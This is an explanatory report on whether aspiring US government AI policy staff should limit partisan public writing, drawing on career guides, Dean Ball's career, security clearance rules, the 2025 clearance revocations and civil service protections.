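# Limiting public partisan writing when aiming for a US government AI policy career

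## What the career guides advise, and for which government jobs

People who want to influence how the United States governs artificial intelligence often look for a job in the federal government, whether in an agency such as the Commerce Department, in the White House, or on the staff of a member of Congress. Some of these jobs go almost exclusively to supporters of one party, while people in others stay on through several presidencies. Employers check candidates' records before hiring them, which is called vetting, and many candidates have years of posts and essays under their own names. Career advisers therefore have to consider how much these candidates should limit their partisan writing, meaning public writing that praises or attacks a party, its leaders or its supporters as such.

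Published career advice warns against partisan ties but also encourages public writing, and 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* does both. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact, wrote this career review in 2026, ahead of the midterm elections. It warns that past associations with one party, including donations, leave a person "effectively locked into that party for many roles" and may rule them out for political appointments while the other party holds the presidency. It also advises readers who still need career capital (the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that help someone get later jobs) to become known for understanding policy, and the first method it lists is "writing online about AI policy questions".

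A person can in principle do both, by writing about rules and never about parties. But the review doesn't advise how to do that, and AI rules have sponsors, signatories and opponents who belong to parties. The same list of next steps also suggests working on an election campaign, since a winning candidate may hire campaign workers as congressional staff. Campaign work ties a person to a party much more strongly than a donation does. In discussing security clearances (formal findings that a person may have access to classified information), the review singles out illegal drug use and doesn't mention posts.

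### Posts, party ties and what each guide warns about

80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing*, an older review, gives the plainest instruction about posts under the heading "Keep a low profile": "Don't publish controversial opinions on social media". It explains that congressional staffers are in the public eye, so someone could lose a job over such posts. The review is undated. Its salary tables use figures from 2013, but other passages mention later events. For the review, 80,000 Hours interviewed a current staffer, a former intern and two senior federal employees, one of whom had also worked in Congress. It gives no example of an office turning down a candidate over a post.

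The word "controversial" matters here because it means something different from "partisan". A post about abortion or Israel can be controversial without mentioning a party, while a friendly post about a senator's re-election is partisan but not very controversial. The staffing review lists willingness to join a political party among its key facts on fit. Taken as a whole, its advice to future staffers is to choose a party and avoid embarrassing it.

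80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) warns that serving as an appointee in one administration can hurt a person's chances in a later administration of the opposing party. It therefore advises thinking "relatively carefully" about political allegiances before declaring them. This is an argument from option value, the worth of keeping a future choice open. The passage is about serving as a political appointee, and 80,000 Hours doesn't claim that a few political posts online would have the same effect. The organisation now directs readers of that article to a newer one, from November 2025, for its current view of where to work.

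80,000 Hours uses its strongest language on party ties for people who work in elections. "Political work colours your public profile for life," according to *US electoral politics*, another of its reviews from 2026. Working for a Republican makes it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa, and the choice also affects hiring at some think tanks. The review still recommends the career to people who suit it, and its first steps include joining a campus political group. It also suggests asking someone who knows the relevant policy field whether campaign work would become a barrier there.

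*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* lists volunteering for a campaign, donating to a candidate, and working in Congress or at certain think tanks as ways people acquire a party affiliation. It does not include online posts among its examples. According to the guide, party affiliation can help a career but can also narrow later options.

In a late-2026 review of AI safety work in national security, 80,000 Hours also cautions that many of the roles "limit your lifestyle and personal expression". The summary doesn't specify which kinds of expression, and the limit applies to people who hold the job, whereas the other warnings concern getting one. 80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* warns that making an issue too prominent or framing it divisively can make legislative progress harder, but it doesn't warn about a job-seeker's posts.

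The familiar rule to keep partisan opinions off the internet if you want a government career combines two warnings. One is about ties such as donations, campaign work and past employers. The other, which 80,000 Hours gives for congressional jobs, is about controversial posts. It is a reasonable guess that an openly partisan post works like a small party tie, but there is no argument for this in the guides. The guides are also not independent of each other, since all but one come from the same organisation, which presumably hears from overlapping circles of people in Washington.

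### Who does the hiring

How much a party tie matters depends on who makes the decision, and that varies a good deal by type of job.

| Job | Who chooses the person | Does party matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Political appointee | The White House or an agency head | Almost always; the job normally ends with the administration |
| Civil servant | The agency, as a career hire | Not as a condition of the job; the person stays when the presidency changes hands |
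| Congressional staffer | A member of Congress or a committee | Almost always |
| Fellow | An outside programme, which places the person in an office | Less for the programme, possibly a lot for the office |
| Contractor or think tank researcher | The outside organisation | Usually not a condition, though some think tanks care |

In its older article, 80,000 Hours estimates that an administration has roughly 4,000 political appointees and rates them as the people likely to have the most influence over AI policy. Many come from universities, think tanks and companies, so they may well have published a lot. The warning about partisan writing applies most strongly to them. 80,000 Hours notes in the 2026 review that these jobs almost always require affiliation with the president's party, so a record that rules someone out under one president could help under the next.

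Staying out of party politics makes the most obvious sense for civil servants. The Senior Executive Service, the top of the career service, has about 7,000 posts just below the political appointees, who may fill up to a tenth of them. The older article suggests working as an apolitical civil servant and taking a political role only if offered one of the most senior positions. However, 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion takes so long. It thinks the route is better for people who are already fairly senior or have built up career capital elsewhere. More recently, the Trump administration has complicated the apolitical route by creating a class of career posts called Schedule Policy/Career. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* puts the number of these posts at about 50,000 and says they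 lack the traditional protections against partisan screening.

Both personal and committee staff in Congress normally work for one party's side. Personal staff work for one senator or representative and handle whatever that office deals with, while committee staff specialise and draft more of the laws. Hiring tends to be informal. According to 80,000 Hours, many offices never advertise a vacancy and instead promote from within or ask people they trust. An applicant's reputation among a few dozen staffers may therefore matter more than any formal check, and a post that one of them remembers could hurt the applicant's chances without the applicant ever knowing. Contacts in the other party are useful too. A 2015 doctoral dissertation by Sara Hagedorn, cited in the staffing review, found that staff were more likely to set their office's policy agenda if they had a strong network, especially a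 bipartisan one.

A fellow has to be acceptable to both the fellowship programme and the office that hosts them. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for instance, places scientists and engineers with members of Congress and committees for a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship in emerging technology policy and publishes the career site Emerging Tech Policy, describes itself as non-partisan. It selects fellows through written questions, interviews and short paid work tests. The placement itself is still not neutral, because a fellow in a senator's office spends the year helping that senator, and people in other offices may infer the fellow's politics from that.

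Contractors and think tanks are outside government, but people move between them and government constantly. RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of federal work, is the best-known example. 80,000 Hours notes that people who otherwise spend their careers in government work at such places early on, or when their party is out of power. The advice to write in public applies most clearly to junior think tank jobs, since publishing is one of their benefits. Someone who followed the advice to "keep a low profile" in every policy job would struggle in these.

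### Telling partisan writing from policy writing

People who limit their partisan writing can still produce what this report calls policy writing, which is public writing that argues for or against a measure on its merits, whichever party backs it. The guides don't make this distinction themselves, though "writing online about AI policy questions" presumably refers to policy writing. Four cases give an idea of how well the distinction works in practice.

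A critique of a chip export rule can be either policy writing or partisan writing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on which advanced chips companies may sell abroad. An analyst who writes that a new licensing threshold is too low, and will cost American firms sales without slowing Chinese developers, is doing policy writing, whichever president's officials drafted the rule. The critique becomes partisan when the analyst adds that such incompetence is typical of Republicans, or of Democrats. Even without that remark, it might conflict with the advice to congressional applicants, because many people in both parties feel strongly about chips and would call the opinion controversial. A writer who followed that advice strictly would have to drop much ordinary policy analysis.

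An insult aimed at a president is easy to classify as partisan, because a president leads a party and an insult contains no argument about policy. This is true even if the writer belongs to the same party or dislikes the president for reasons unrelated to party. A careful 3,000-word essay on an executive order with one contemptuous line about the president is harder to classify. Most of the essay is policy writing, but the contemptuous line is the part that fits in a screenshot, so it would be wise to treat the whole essay as partisan for vetting purposes.

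Support for a bill that one party sponsors looks more partisan than it is. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Its supporters included Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI researcher, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. 80,000 Hours uses the episode to show how much views on AI differ within a party. Someone who argued for the bill on its merits was doing policy writing, and was disagreeing with a leading Democrat.

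It is harder to avoid seeming partisan when writing about bills in Congress. According to the same review, the most moderate Democrat is now to the left of the most moderate Republican on the most widely used measure of voting records. Readers can therefore infer a lot from a sponsor's party, and they may assume it also reflects the views of the bill's supporters. Posts that each pass the test may still seem partisan together. If someone writes ten posts in favour of ten bills, all from one party, a hiring manager will notice the pattern before reading any of the arguments.

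The definition helps least with the last case. Suppose a writer calls for compulsory safety testing of advanced AI models but has never mentioned a party or donated to one. Under the definition, this is policy writing, but some readers will still hear it as a Democratic position, or as the position of whichever camp they last heard it from. 80,000 Hours lists this association among the ways a policy worker can do harm, because tying AI safety to one ideological camp makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. The association isn't fixed, though. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California with a master's degree in AI, chaired the House's bipartisan task force on AI.

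Writers can partly control how such an essay comes across through their choice of outlet, examples and allies to quote. But the definition covers only the text, while an employer vetting a candidate goes by an impression of the person. Staff in a Republican committee office and a Democratic one could read the same essay on model testing and form different impressions of its author's politics.

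## Arguments for keeping quiet, writing in public and choosing a party

If two offices can read the same essay and disagree about its author's politics, a cautious person may decide to publish nothing that touches on parties. Other advisers think this gives up too much, because employers don't hire beginners they have never heard of. Some people see little point in staying acceptable to both parties, since many of the jobs they want go to people who have chosen one.

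### Keeping quiet

The main argument for keeping quiet is that it preserves career options. A post can outlast a presidency, either online or in someone's screenshots. 80,000 Hours notes that the presidency has switched parties in each of the last three elections, so a 23-year-old should expect to look for work under both parties more than once.

A partisan post also does little for a beginner. Few people read it, and those who do could have found the same opinion elsewhere. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a student has a one in ten chance of someday being in line for an appointment from the party she is about to insult, and that the insult would lose her the job one time in ten. The post then carries a 1% chance of losing her an appointment. That risk probably outweighs the benefit of a joke seen by forty people. Someone already known for fifty hostile posts loses little by adding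 another, so the argument is most useful to people who haven't started.

Keeping quiet is also only useful to people who might take a government job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* suggests that some people stay neutral in case they are unexpectedly offered a great job in Washington, when the best jobs go to people who have already built contacts there. It estimates that building those contacts takes six months to a year. It also expresses doubt about people who say they need to stay neutral but have no plans to enter government, because they rarely bother with kinds of neutrality that don't save them money.

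Another argument for restraint is that taking sides on unrelated issues could hurt AI safety as a cause. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* accepts that AI safety is political, since its supporters ask governments to control exports and regulate computing power, but opposes "hobby politics", meaning fights that the work doesn't require. *You're an AI Expert, Not an Influencer* illustrates the problem with an invented scandal about a garden worm. Concern about AI doesn't yet follow party lines, so an AI expert's audience includes people on both sides of the worm question, and a post about worms would split that audience for no gain.

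It isn't clear how much individual posts contribute to a party label, though. One commenter in a related forum discussion instead blames the Biden administration's adoption of some of the fairly technical proposals advocates brought to it, which the commenter says was enough to turn many Republicans against ideas they had held no strong view on. If that is right, an advocate could avoid every partisan remark and still be associated with one party. Another participant concluded from the same episode that advocates should insist that any bill they endorse has sponsors from both parties.

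The main objection to keeping quiet is that if everyone who understands AI and might want a government job stopped commenting, the public would hear mostly from people who know less or have given up on such jobs. The objection is strongest against people who avoid policy writing as well as partisan writing. Partisan commentary is plentiful, so readers would lose little if a few AI researchers stopped adding to it. However, some useful facts about AI policy are facts about politicians, such as who blocked a bill. *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an essay addressed to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can, argues that most of them should stay non-partisan but that someone should be willing to name names.

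In a thread about political donations on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, one commenter offered Richard Hanania as a counterexample. Hanania is a controversial political writer with a large following on the right, and the commenter pointed out that he has influenced policy despite posting things far more inflammatory than any donation. The commenter also thought that weighing one's image before donating was a typically Democratic habit, which some Republicans might dislike more than the donation itself. Readers impressed by Hanania's results might consider defending their honest views openly, the reverse of what the post advised.

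A critic replied that Hanania's attacks on Trump had probably cost him influence on the right, and that neither party would give him a post, which the commenter had already conceded. The critic thought one unusual man was poor evidence against the many cases of people who had lost out on jobs. When the commenter objected that a more careful Hanania would never have become popular, the critic answered that the right approach depends on whether the goal is "serving in the government or becoming a widely read Substacker". The critic is right about people who want a job, because a hiring manager needs someone the rest of the office can work with, and having readers, as Hanania does, doesn't show that. But the critic accepted that the world would be worse if everyone censored themselves as much as Washington careers encourage them to.

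### Writing in public

Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours and former political staffer, sums up his personal advice as "get good, be known". He argues that being known matters because employers can't observe an applicant's thinking directly, and a CV conveys little of someone's skills or views. A commenter under his post added that employers are pessimistic about applicants in general and struggle to tell which ones are excellent, so they may prefer one candidate who is demonstrably good to a group who might be better but whose skills nobody can check. If only the group applies, they may hire nobody. A good essay can therefore lead to a hire that wouldn't otherwise have happened, as well as move its author ahead of a rival.

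Beard makes an exception for careers where people need to guard their online reputation and keep inflammatory opinions and unfinished work off the internet. Even in those careers, he thinks people are too cautious, especially early on, because many hiring managers would rather read a thoughtful blog post than guess at someone's ability from a CV. A reader then asked whether this was true of US policy, where the best-known experts have often spent twenty years in government and staffers are mostly "seen and not heard".

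Beard conceded part of this. He replied that would-be staffers and think tank researchers need to be careful about how they come across online, and that beginners should first earn trust by doing good work on whatever agenda their office assigns them. Being known still matters in policy, but being known to a small group who can vouch for you may be enough. Ways to reach that group include publishing in policy outlets, talking to people at events and asking experts questions.

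This concession is bigger than it looks, because if a dozen people in Washington can vouch for someone, an employer has the evidence of skill that Beard says employers lack. There are also no public posts for anyone to search. But this works best for people who already live in Washington or can afford to visit. For a student in Ohio with no contacts, writing may be the only way to meet those people.

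Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, is much more enthusiastic about writing in public. In ChinaTalk's *Policy*, his guide for people starting out, he calls it "the most surefire way to get your first job in policy". He argues that applicants outnumber junior jobs, that most of those jobs go through connections and unpaid internships, and that good grades don't show an employer how someone thinks. Perhaps five people notice a good piece of work at a consulting firm, while any potential employer can find a good post. The audience doesn't need to be large. Schneider reckons that a month of weekly posts on a narrow topic brings about 100 subscribers from the field, and that many think tank reports get fewer than fifty downloads.

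Schneider has an obvious stake in newsletters, and 80,000 Hours sponsored the guide. He also tells readers to discount career advice heavily, including his own, because most people recommend whatever they did themselves.

Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service makes a more modest claim in ChinaTalk's *Doing Big Things in Policy*. He describes public writing as "almost lead generation" because it gets the writer a meeting, which has to be followed by further work, much of it never made public. His example is Thomas Hochman, an energy policy researcher who built a profile through his writing. Hochman gives a lot of credit to duller work. He spent a summer and early autumn phoning state environmental departments about permits, which he says led to an executive order and a new law. Kumar Garg, a former White House official in the same conversation, warned that some writers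 get so attached to their public persona that they won't do work they can't talk about.

Writing can also help people who never publish it. TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and in its *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy?*, former intern Emmy Ly advises engineers to write "early and often." She recommends it as practice, since even rough memos teach a newcomer the field's concepts and jargon. A cautious applicant could get all of that while keeping the memos private.

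### Choosing a party

People who favour choosing a party can also appeal to option value. Staying neutral keeps an option open only if someone would hire a neutral person, and almost nobody would for political appointments or most congressional jobs. If the parties keep alternating, a committed Republican can hope for an appointment in about half of all presidential terms, while someone with no party may be unappealing in all of them.

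In its advice on elections, 80,000 Hours makes the strongest practical case for choosing a party. Elected officials, including some at the highest levels, hire former campaign staff for both executive and legislative jobs. Campaigns don't require particular credentials and almost always welcome volunteers, who can often start within weeks. Because the teams are small and overworked, competent people get responsibility quickly. Someone who does well on a local race can move to a campaign for governor or president in the next cycle.

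80,000 Hours also thinks the work suits people who expect AI to transform society soon, since elections happen on fixed dates and produce results within a year or two. The same expectation weakens the case for neutrality, because a job under a different president in eight years is worth much less to someone who thinks governments will make the most important AI decisions in the next three years.

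Besides making it harder to get jobs with the other party, campaign work can change what people want. 80,000 Hours calls this value drift. It says that the longer people work inside a political coalition, the more easily they adopt its priorities, until they are working for the party's success and no longer ask whether they could do more elsewhere. For this reason, it suggests that people who are somewhat wary of politics may be a better fit. Someone who joined a party to influence AI policy should take the risk seriously, because few campaigns are about AI.

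These arguments give little support to partisan posting. A volunteer who knocks on doors for three months gets colleagues who may later hire them or recommend them to a new member of Congress. Mocking the other party online for the same three months carries much of the same career risk, and the person may not meet anyone useful. A person can also choose a party and stay polite about the other one.

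*Politics is an EA blindspot* recommends that more movements aim for bipartisanship, with committed advocates, operatives and funders in both parties, instead of asking everyone to be neutral. This would address the worry about attaching a party label to AI safety, provided that enough people join each party. If nearly all the volunteers join the same one, AI safety will be more closely associated with that party than before.

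### Dean Ball's path into and out of the White House

Dean Ball had a long career before he launched a newsletter on AI. He joined the White House as a senior policy adviser on AI about fifteen months after the launch, and people often cite him as proof that writing works. According to the podcast Hidden Forces, he had earned a history degree at Hamilton College and held senior positions at the Manhattan Institute, the Calvin Coolidge Presidential Foundation and Stanford's Hoover Institution, all of them on the right or friendly to it. His background was mostly in state and local policy. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball's *Navigating AI Policy* (2025), Ball told his interviewers that he had been a conservative since he was 18.

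After about ten years in think tanks, Ball quit his job to write about AI and launched the newsletter Hyperdimensional in January 2024. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed him for The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, recalls that Ball's profile rose when he criticised SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. Labenz never fully agreed with him but was impressed that he softened his criticism as the bill changed. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How I Work* (2025), Ball says he started writing about AI and "sent that writing to many people until one of them hired me". The employer was presumably the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where he was a research fellow on AI until he entered government.

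Ball got a White House job without applying for one. A week or two after Trump won in November 2024, he published an essay on what he thought the government should do about AI. Some people he knew who were joining the new administration got in touch. He was soon talking to Michael Kratsios, the incoming director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who asked whether he would like to come into government. Ball told Labenz that getting the offer was easier than getting hired. The office has a small budget set by Congress, and it took months to find an administrative route to hire him. He started in mid-April 2025 and led the drafting of the administration's AI Action Plan.

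He left on 11 August, less than four months later, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*. He told Frazier and Rozenshtein he left partly because carrying out the plan needed a manager, and he thought he would be a B-plus one. He also wanted to float ideas freely, which a White House staffer can't do without causing incidents and probably getting fired. So although his writing had helped him get the job, he had to limit it once he was there. He says Washington veterans still found him unusually frank.

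Ball became a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and started criticising the administration in public. In March 2026, Ezra Klein of The New York Times introduced him as "furious" over its treatment of the AI company Anthropic, in an interview quoted by *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026). *OpenAI taps Trump's former AI adviser* (2026) reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made him a visiting fellow that same month. His criticism evidently didn't make him unwelcome on the right, though a fellowship is much easier to get than another government appointment.

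In June 2026 Ball announced that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a new team on frontier AI policy. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the industry and the government. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* that he wouldn't have taken the job without full control over his newsletter and his posts, and that he has always tried to match the tone of his public writing to his role.

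Ball's career supports choosing a party at least as strongly as it supports writing in public. The essay explains why the new administration picked him over other conservatives with think tank jobs. His ten years in conservative institutions explain why people joining a Republican administration knew him, and why his party affiliation wasn't a problem when they called. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* gives a similar reading, describing Ball as a prolific policy writer with a great network whose traditional conservative career did not keep his options open with Democrats.

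Ball says he would have published much the same essay if Kamala Harris had won, though with less hope that anyone would act on it. That makes it policy writing and suggests that he didn't need partisan posts to get noticed, but not that a neutral writer would have got the same call. Ball himself worries that his career "is not a template worth following", and most newsletters don't lead to a White House job.

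### Where the arguments part

People who advise writing in public and people who advise keeping quiet both assume that those who hire see what candidates have written, but they disagree about how. Schneider pictures a staffer in their twenties or thirties who comes across a useful post at work and remembers who wrote it. Cautious advisers picture someone who already has a candidate's name and searches for the worst thing the candidate has written. Both happen, and the search is more likely for a senior appointment than for a junior job at a think tank.

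People also disagree about how much an old post matters. Schneider tells readers to "highly discount" the fear that one will someday block their confirmation to a senior job, and points out that J.D. Vance wondered in 2016 whether Trump was America's Hitler and is now vice president. But Vance had become one of Trump's best-known supporters before Trump picked him, and a junior applicant rarely gets the chance to change sides so visibly. Schneider's advice also depends on the writer not attacking people personally. He warns of Neera Tanden, whose nomination as Joe Biden's budget director failed after senators objected to her tweets. He and the cautious advisers would therefore delete many of the same posts. For people who are still nervous, he suggests starting anonymously, as the writer N.S. Lyons did before taking a job in the Trump administration.

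The disagreement would matter much less if policy writing brought the same visibility as partisan writing, but it probably attracts fewer readers. Hanania's critic on LessWrong noted that many of the media figures with the biggest followings, on both sides, are hardcore partisans. But a job-seeker doesn't need a big following, and a hundred subscribers who work on chip exports are more useful than 50,000 who enjoy partisan attacks. Policy writing may not be enough without a party tie, however. The newsletter writers and podcasters Schneider lists as having gone into government all joined a Republican administration, and Ball, at least, had spent a decade among conservatives before anyone in the administration read his essay.

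## Whether political writing can cost a clearance or a civil service job

Under the written rules, an ordinary partisan post is not a reason to deny someone a clearance or a career civil service job, whereas a senator's office can reject an applicant over any post it dislikes. Officials who decide on clearances are supposed to apply published criteria, and agencies hiring civil servants must obey a law against political discrimination. But since January 2025 the Trump administration has cancelled some clearances without applying the criteria, and it has made thousands of career officials easier to dismiss.

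### What the clearance guidelines cover

The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, sets the criteria for clearances in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), known as Directive 4. Its thirteen guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, debt and drugs, and none mentions party membership or political opinion. The directive also lists grounds on which the government doesn't discriminate, including race, religion, sex and national origin, but political opinion isn't among them. Adjudicators, the officials who decide each case, are therefore not instructed to count party opinions against an applicant, nor are they explicitly told to ignore them.

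A post is most obviously a problem under Guideline A, which concerns allegiance to the United States. It covers advocating sabotage, terrorism or sedition, and sympathizing with people who use force or other illegal means to influence the government or stop officials doing their jobs. On paper, an applicant of any party who cheered on an arson attack on an immigration office would be in trouble. Henderson (2019), a commentary on the guidelines, describes Guideline A as concerned with unlawful speech and action, apart from a broad clause added in 2017 about placing another country's interests above those of the United States. An essay urging the government to give up its lead in AI for the sake of other countries is arguably more likely to fall under that clause than an insult to the president, though an adjudicator would have to read the essay very uncharitably to apply it.

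Guideline E, on personal conduct, is vaguer. It covers questionable judgement and dishonesty, and it lets an adjudicator combine several minor problems into a pattern. Its examples include "disruptive, violent, or other inappropriate behavior", which might include months of abuse aimed at named colleagues. It also covers secrets that a foreign intelligence service could use as leverage, including activities that would damage a person's standing if exposed. Writing anonymously, as Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk suggests to nervous beginners, could therefore create a problem if the posts would embarrass their author. Lying to an investigator about the account would be far worse, since refusing to answer truthfully normally leads to denial.

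Policy writing can raise a separate concern under Guideline L, which covers outside activities. The guideline lists paid or voluntary work for any organisation that publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology, because such work might conflict with a person's duty to protect secrets. A think tank that publishes on chip exports fits that description. This mostly affects people who want to continue such work while holding a clearance, and giving it up when asked normally resolves the concern.

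Career advisers' warnings about clearances also do not mention opinions. In *Working in US AI policy*, 80,000 Hours warns about recreational drug use in the previous five years, dual citizenship and many close friendships with foreign citizens. It recommends keeping a record of ten years of travel dates and addresses, and the name of someone who can confirm each address. Directive 4 is milder on dual citizenship, which it does not treat as disqualifying by itself.

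### What investigators may collect

The Security Executive Agent's *Collection, Use, and Retention of Publicly Available Social Media Information* (2016), known as Directive 5, lets agencies look at applicants' public social media. ODNI's announcement of the policy, *DNI Clapper Signs New Policy on Social Media for Federal Background Investigations* (2016), makes clear that they don't have to. Applicants therefore can't be sure whether anyone will read their old posts.

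The agency must get the applicant's signature on a release form, which gives notice of the search, before it collects anything. Investigators may then collect public material about the applicant's associations, behaviour and conduct if it bears on one of the guidelines. They may not ask for passwords, make the applicant log in to a private account, send a friend request or get a third party to do so. But "public" includes anything available by subscription or purchase, so a paywalled newsletter counts.

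If investigators find something potentially disqualifying, they must make serious efforts to confirm that it concerns the applicant, and then expand the investigation to resolve it. The agency can't deny a clearance based solely on unverified social media information. These rules protect people from mistaken identity and fake screenshots, but they offer less protection to someone who wrote the post.

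### A harsh post about a president

Suppose a 24-year-old applies for a Commerce Department job that requires a clearance. Two years earlier she posted, under her own name, that the president was a corrupt liar and that anyone who worked for him should be ashamed. The post is rude and partisan, but lawful.

An investigator might never see the post. If one does, the first test is whether it bears on a guideline, and it is hard to name one that it does. Guideline A is about allegiance to the United States, and contempt for a president isn't disloyalty to the country. She hasn't advocated force or expressed sympathy with anyone who uses it. The guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference don't apply because the post has nothing to do with another country.

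The remaining concern is judgement, under Guideline E. The adjudicator has to consider the whole person, including how serious the conduct was, how long ago and how often it happened, and how old the writer was at the time. One rude post at 22 should have no effect. Three hundred abusive posts, some sent to her manager's family, might look like a pattern of questionable judgement, whether they were about politics or football.

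Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If she had written that someone should shoot the president, Guideline A would apply, and she might have committed a crime. If she had urged a crowd to use force to stop officials from counting votes, her party would make no difference. And if an investigator asked about the original post and she denied writing it, the lie could disqualify her from a clearance, even though the post would not have.

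A hostile adjudicator still has some discretion. Directive 4 requires adjudicators to resolve any doubt in favour of national security, and "questionable judgment" can be read broadly. The example shows how the rules should work when the people applying them act in good faith.

### The 2025 revocations

On 20 January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of the surviving signatories of an October 2020 letter. In it, 51 former intelligence officials had written that the way emails from Hunter Biden's laptop emerged looked like a Russian information operation. In the order, Trump accused them of using the prestige of the intelligence agencies to help Joe Biden's campaign. This is the clearest case of people losing clearances over political writing. But the signatories were using the authority of their former offices two weeks before an election, which is very different from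 a student posting about politics.

A second list, in March 2025, consisted largely of Trump's political opponents. ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026) names Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and Elizabeth Cheney among them. The list also included Mark Zaid, a lawyer who had represented the whistleblower whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment.

On 19 August, Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard announced on X that she had revoked 37 more clearances, accusing the holders of politicising intelligence, among other things. The Associated Press reported that several had signed a 2019 letter critical of Trump. In *Purged by Tweet*, Harry Hannah (2026) describes being on the list after 41 years in intelligence. He had no Facebook or X account and learned the news from a friend, who was puzzled because Hannah's writings had not been "that directly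 anti-Trump". A year later, he still didn't know what he had supposedly done. He believes the purpose was to frighten people still in government into silence.

Hannah's account is only one person's, it appeared in the newsletter of a group critical of Trump, and he had evidently written something. But it still counts against the idea that staying off social media keeps a person safe. Deleting a few posts won't help much if the people drawing up a list use old letters, past assignments and associations.

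The three lists name about a hundred people, while roughly four million hold clearances. Nearly all of them were former officials, politicians or lawyers, and none was a junior applicant. This is only slightly reassuring for a beginner, because denials at the application stage are private and would rarely be reported in the press.

### What the courts have done

Judges have very little power over the substance of a clearance decision. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that an outside body without expertise can't review an agency's prediction about whether someone will protect secrets. The federal appeals court in Washington has since applied that reasoning to constitutional claims. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reports that an appeals panel in Chicago also relied on Egan in April 2026 to reject a retaliation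 claim.

In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore Zaid's clearance while *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* continued. Ali reasoned that Zaid was challenging the process, which denied him the individual assessment that other people get, and that courts can review the process even if they can't review the judgement behind a revocation. He also found that the government had retaliated against Zaid for petitioning it on his clients' behalf, which he called "activity the First Amendment protects" (quoted in Law&Crime). Four other judges in the same court had already blocked similar revocations aimed at law firms.

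The government appealed. According to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*, it agreed in January 2026 to obey the order during the appeal, but left open the possibility of revoking the clearance again for new reasons. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer argued that courts can't review a president's revocation whatever the motive, even if it was the holder's race or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe.

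All five rulings concern lawyers whose clients the president disliked, and all depend on the fact that the government followed no normal process. They would do little to help the 24-year-old with the rude post if an adjudicator followed the usual steps and gave "questionable judgment" as the reason. She could ask for the internal review that an executive order guarantees, but she probably couldn't get a court to decide whether the real reason was her politics.

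### Hiring for career posts

The law gives applicants for civil service jobs more protection. Section 2302 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code prohibits officials from discriminating for or against an employee or applicant because of political affiliation. A manager who rejected an applicant because her posts showed she was a Democrat would be breaking the law. The case would be much less clear if the manager rejected her because the posts were abusive and the job involved calming angry companies. She would also struggle to prove which reason was real. The Office of Special Counsel, which investigates such complaints, is meant to be independent, but Trump dismissed its head in February 2025.

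The Constitution also protects applicants. In Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois (1990), the governor's office could grant exceptions to a state hiring freeze. The plaintiffs alleged that the governor's staff checked whether candidates had voted in Republican primaries and had the support of local party officials. One plaintiff said he was refused a job as a prison guard because he lacked that support. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment forbids basing hiring, promotion or transfer on party support, unless party affiliation is an appropriate requirement for the job. It plainly isn't for a prison guard, but the answer is less clear for a career official who drafts AI policy for an agency head.

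The administration's May 2025 hiring plan tested these protections. Under it, agencies were to put four short essay questions to applicants for most career jobs, including fairly junior ones. One asked applicants how they would help advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities, and invited them to pick one or two that mattered to them. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, later told agencies not to screen out people who left the questions blank.

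In November 2025, three unions sued in federal court in Massachusetts, arguing that the question was a loyalty test that violated applicants' freedom of speech. The government argues that employees have to carry out a president's policies, so it can reasonably ask how they would. That would be more convincing if the government didn't also ask applicants which of the policies were significant to them.

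An AI policy applicant may find the question easier than most applicants do, because even a critic of the president can honestly support parts of the executive orders on AI. A published essay on one of those orders would make a good answer more credible, while published insults aimed at the president would make it look insincere, even though no rule allows the reviewer to reject the applicant for being a Democrat. Applicants should check whether the job announcement still includes the question.

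### Schedule Policy/Career

Someone who gets hired may still lose the job if a later manager can dismiss them easily. The Office of Personnel Management issued the final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career in February 2026, and at the beginning of June, Trump ordered the first large group of posts into it. *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers* (Bogardus, 2026) put the number at close to 8,000, well below the earlier estimate of 50,000. Agencies had one week to make the change, according to *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026).

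The number may grow. *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the department was looking for more posts to convert in August, and quotes an employee who described the effort as "moving relatively fast". A lawsuit against the rule was still under way in late October, when the group Justice Connection filed a brief supporting the lawsuit. Justice Connection's *OPM's Schedule P/C Rule Would Undermine Federal Employees' Constitutional Rights* (2026) argues that the rule would let agencies fire career staff over their political beliefs.

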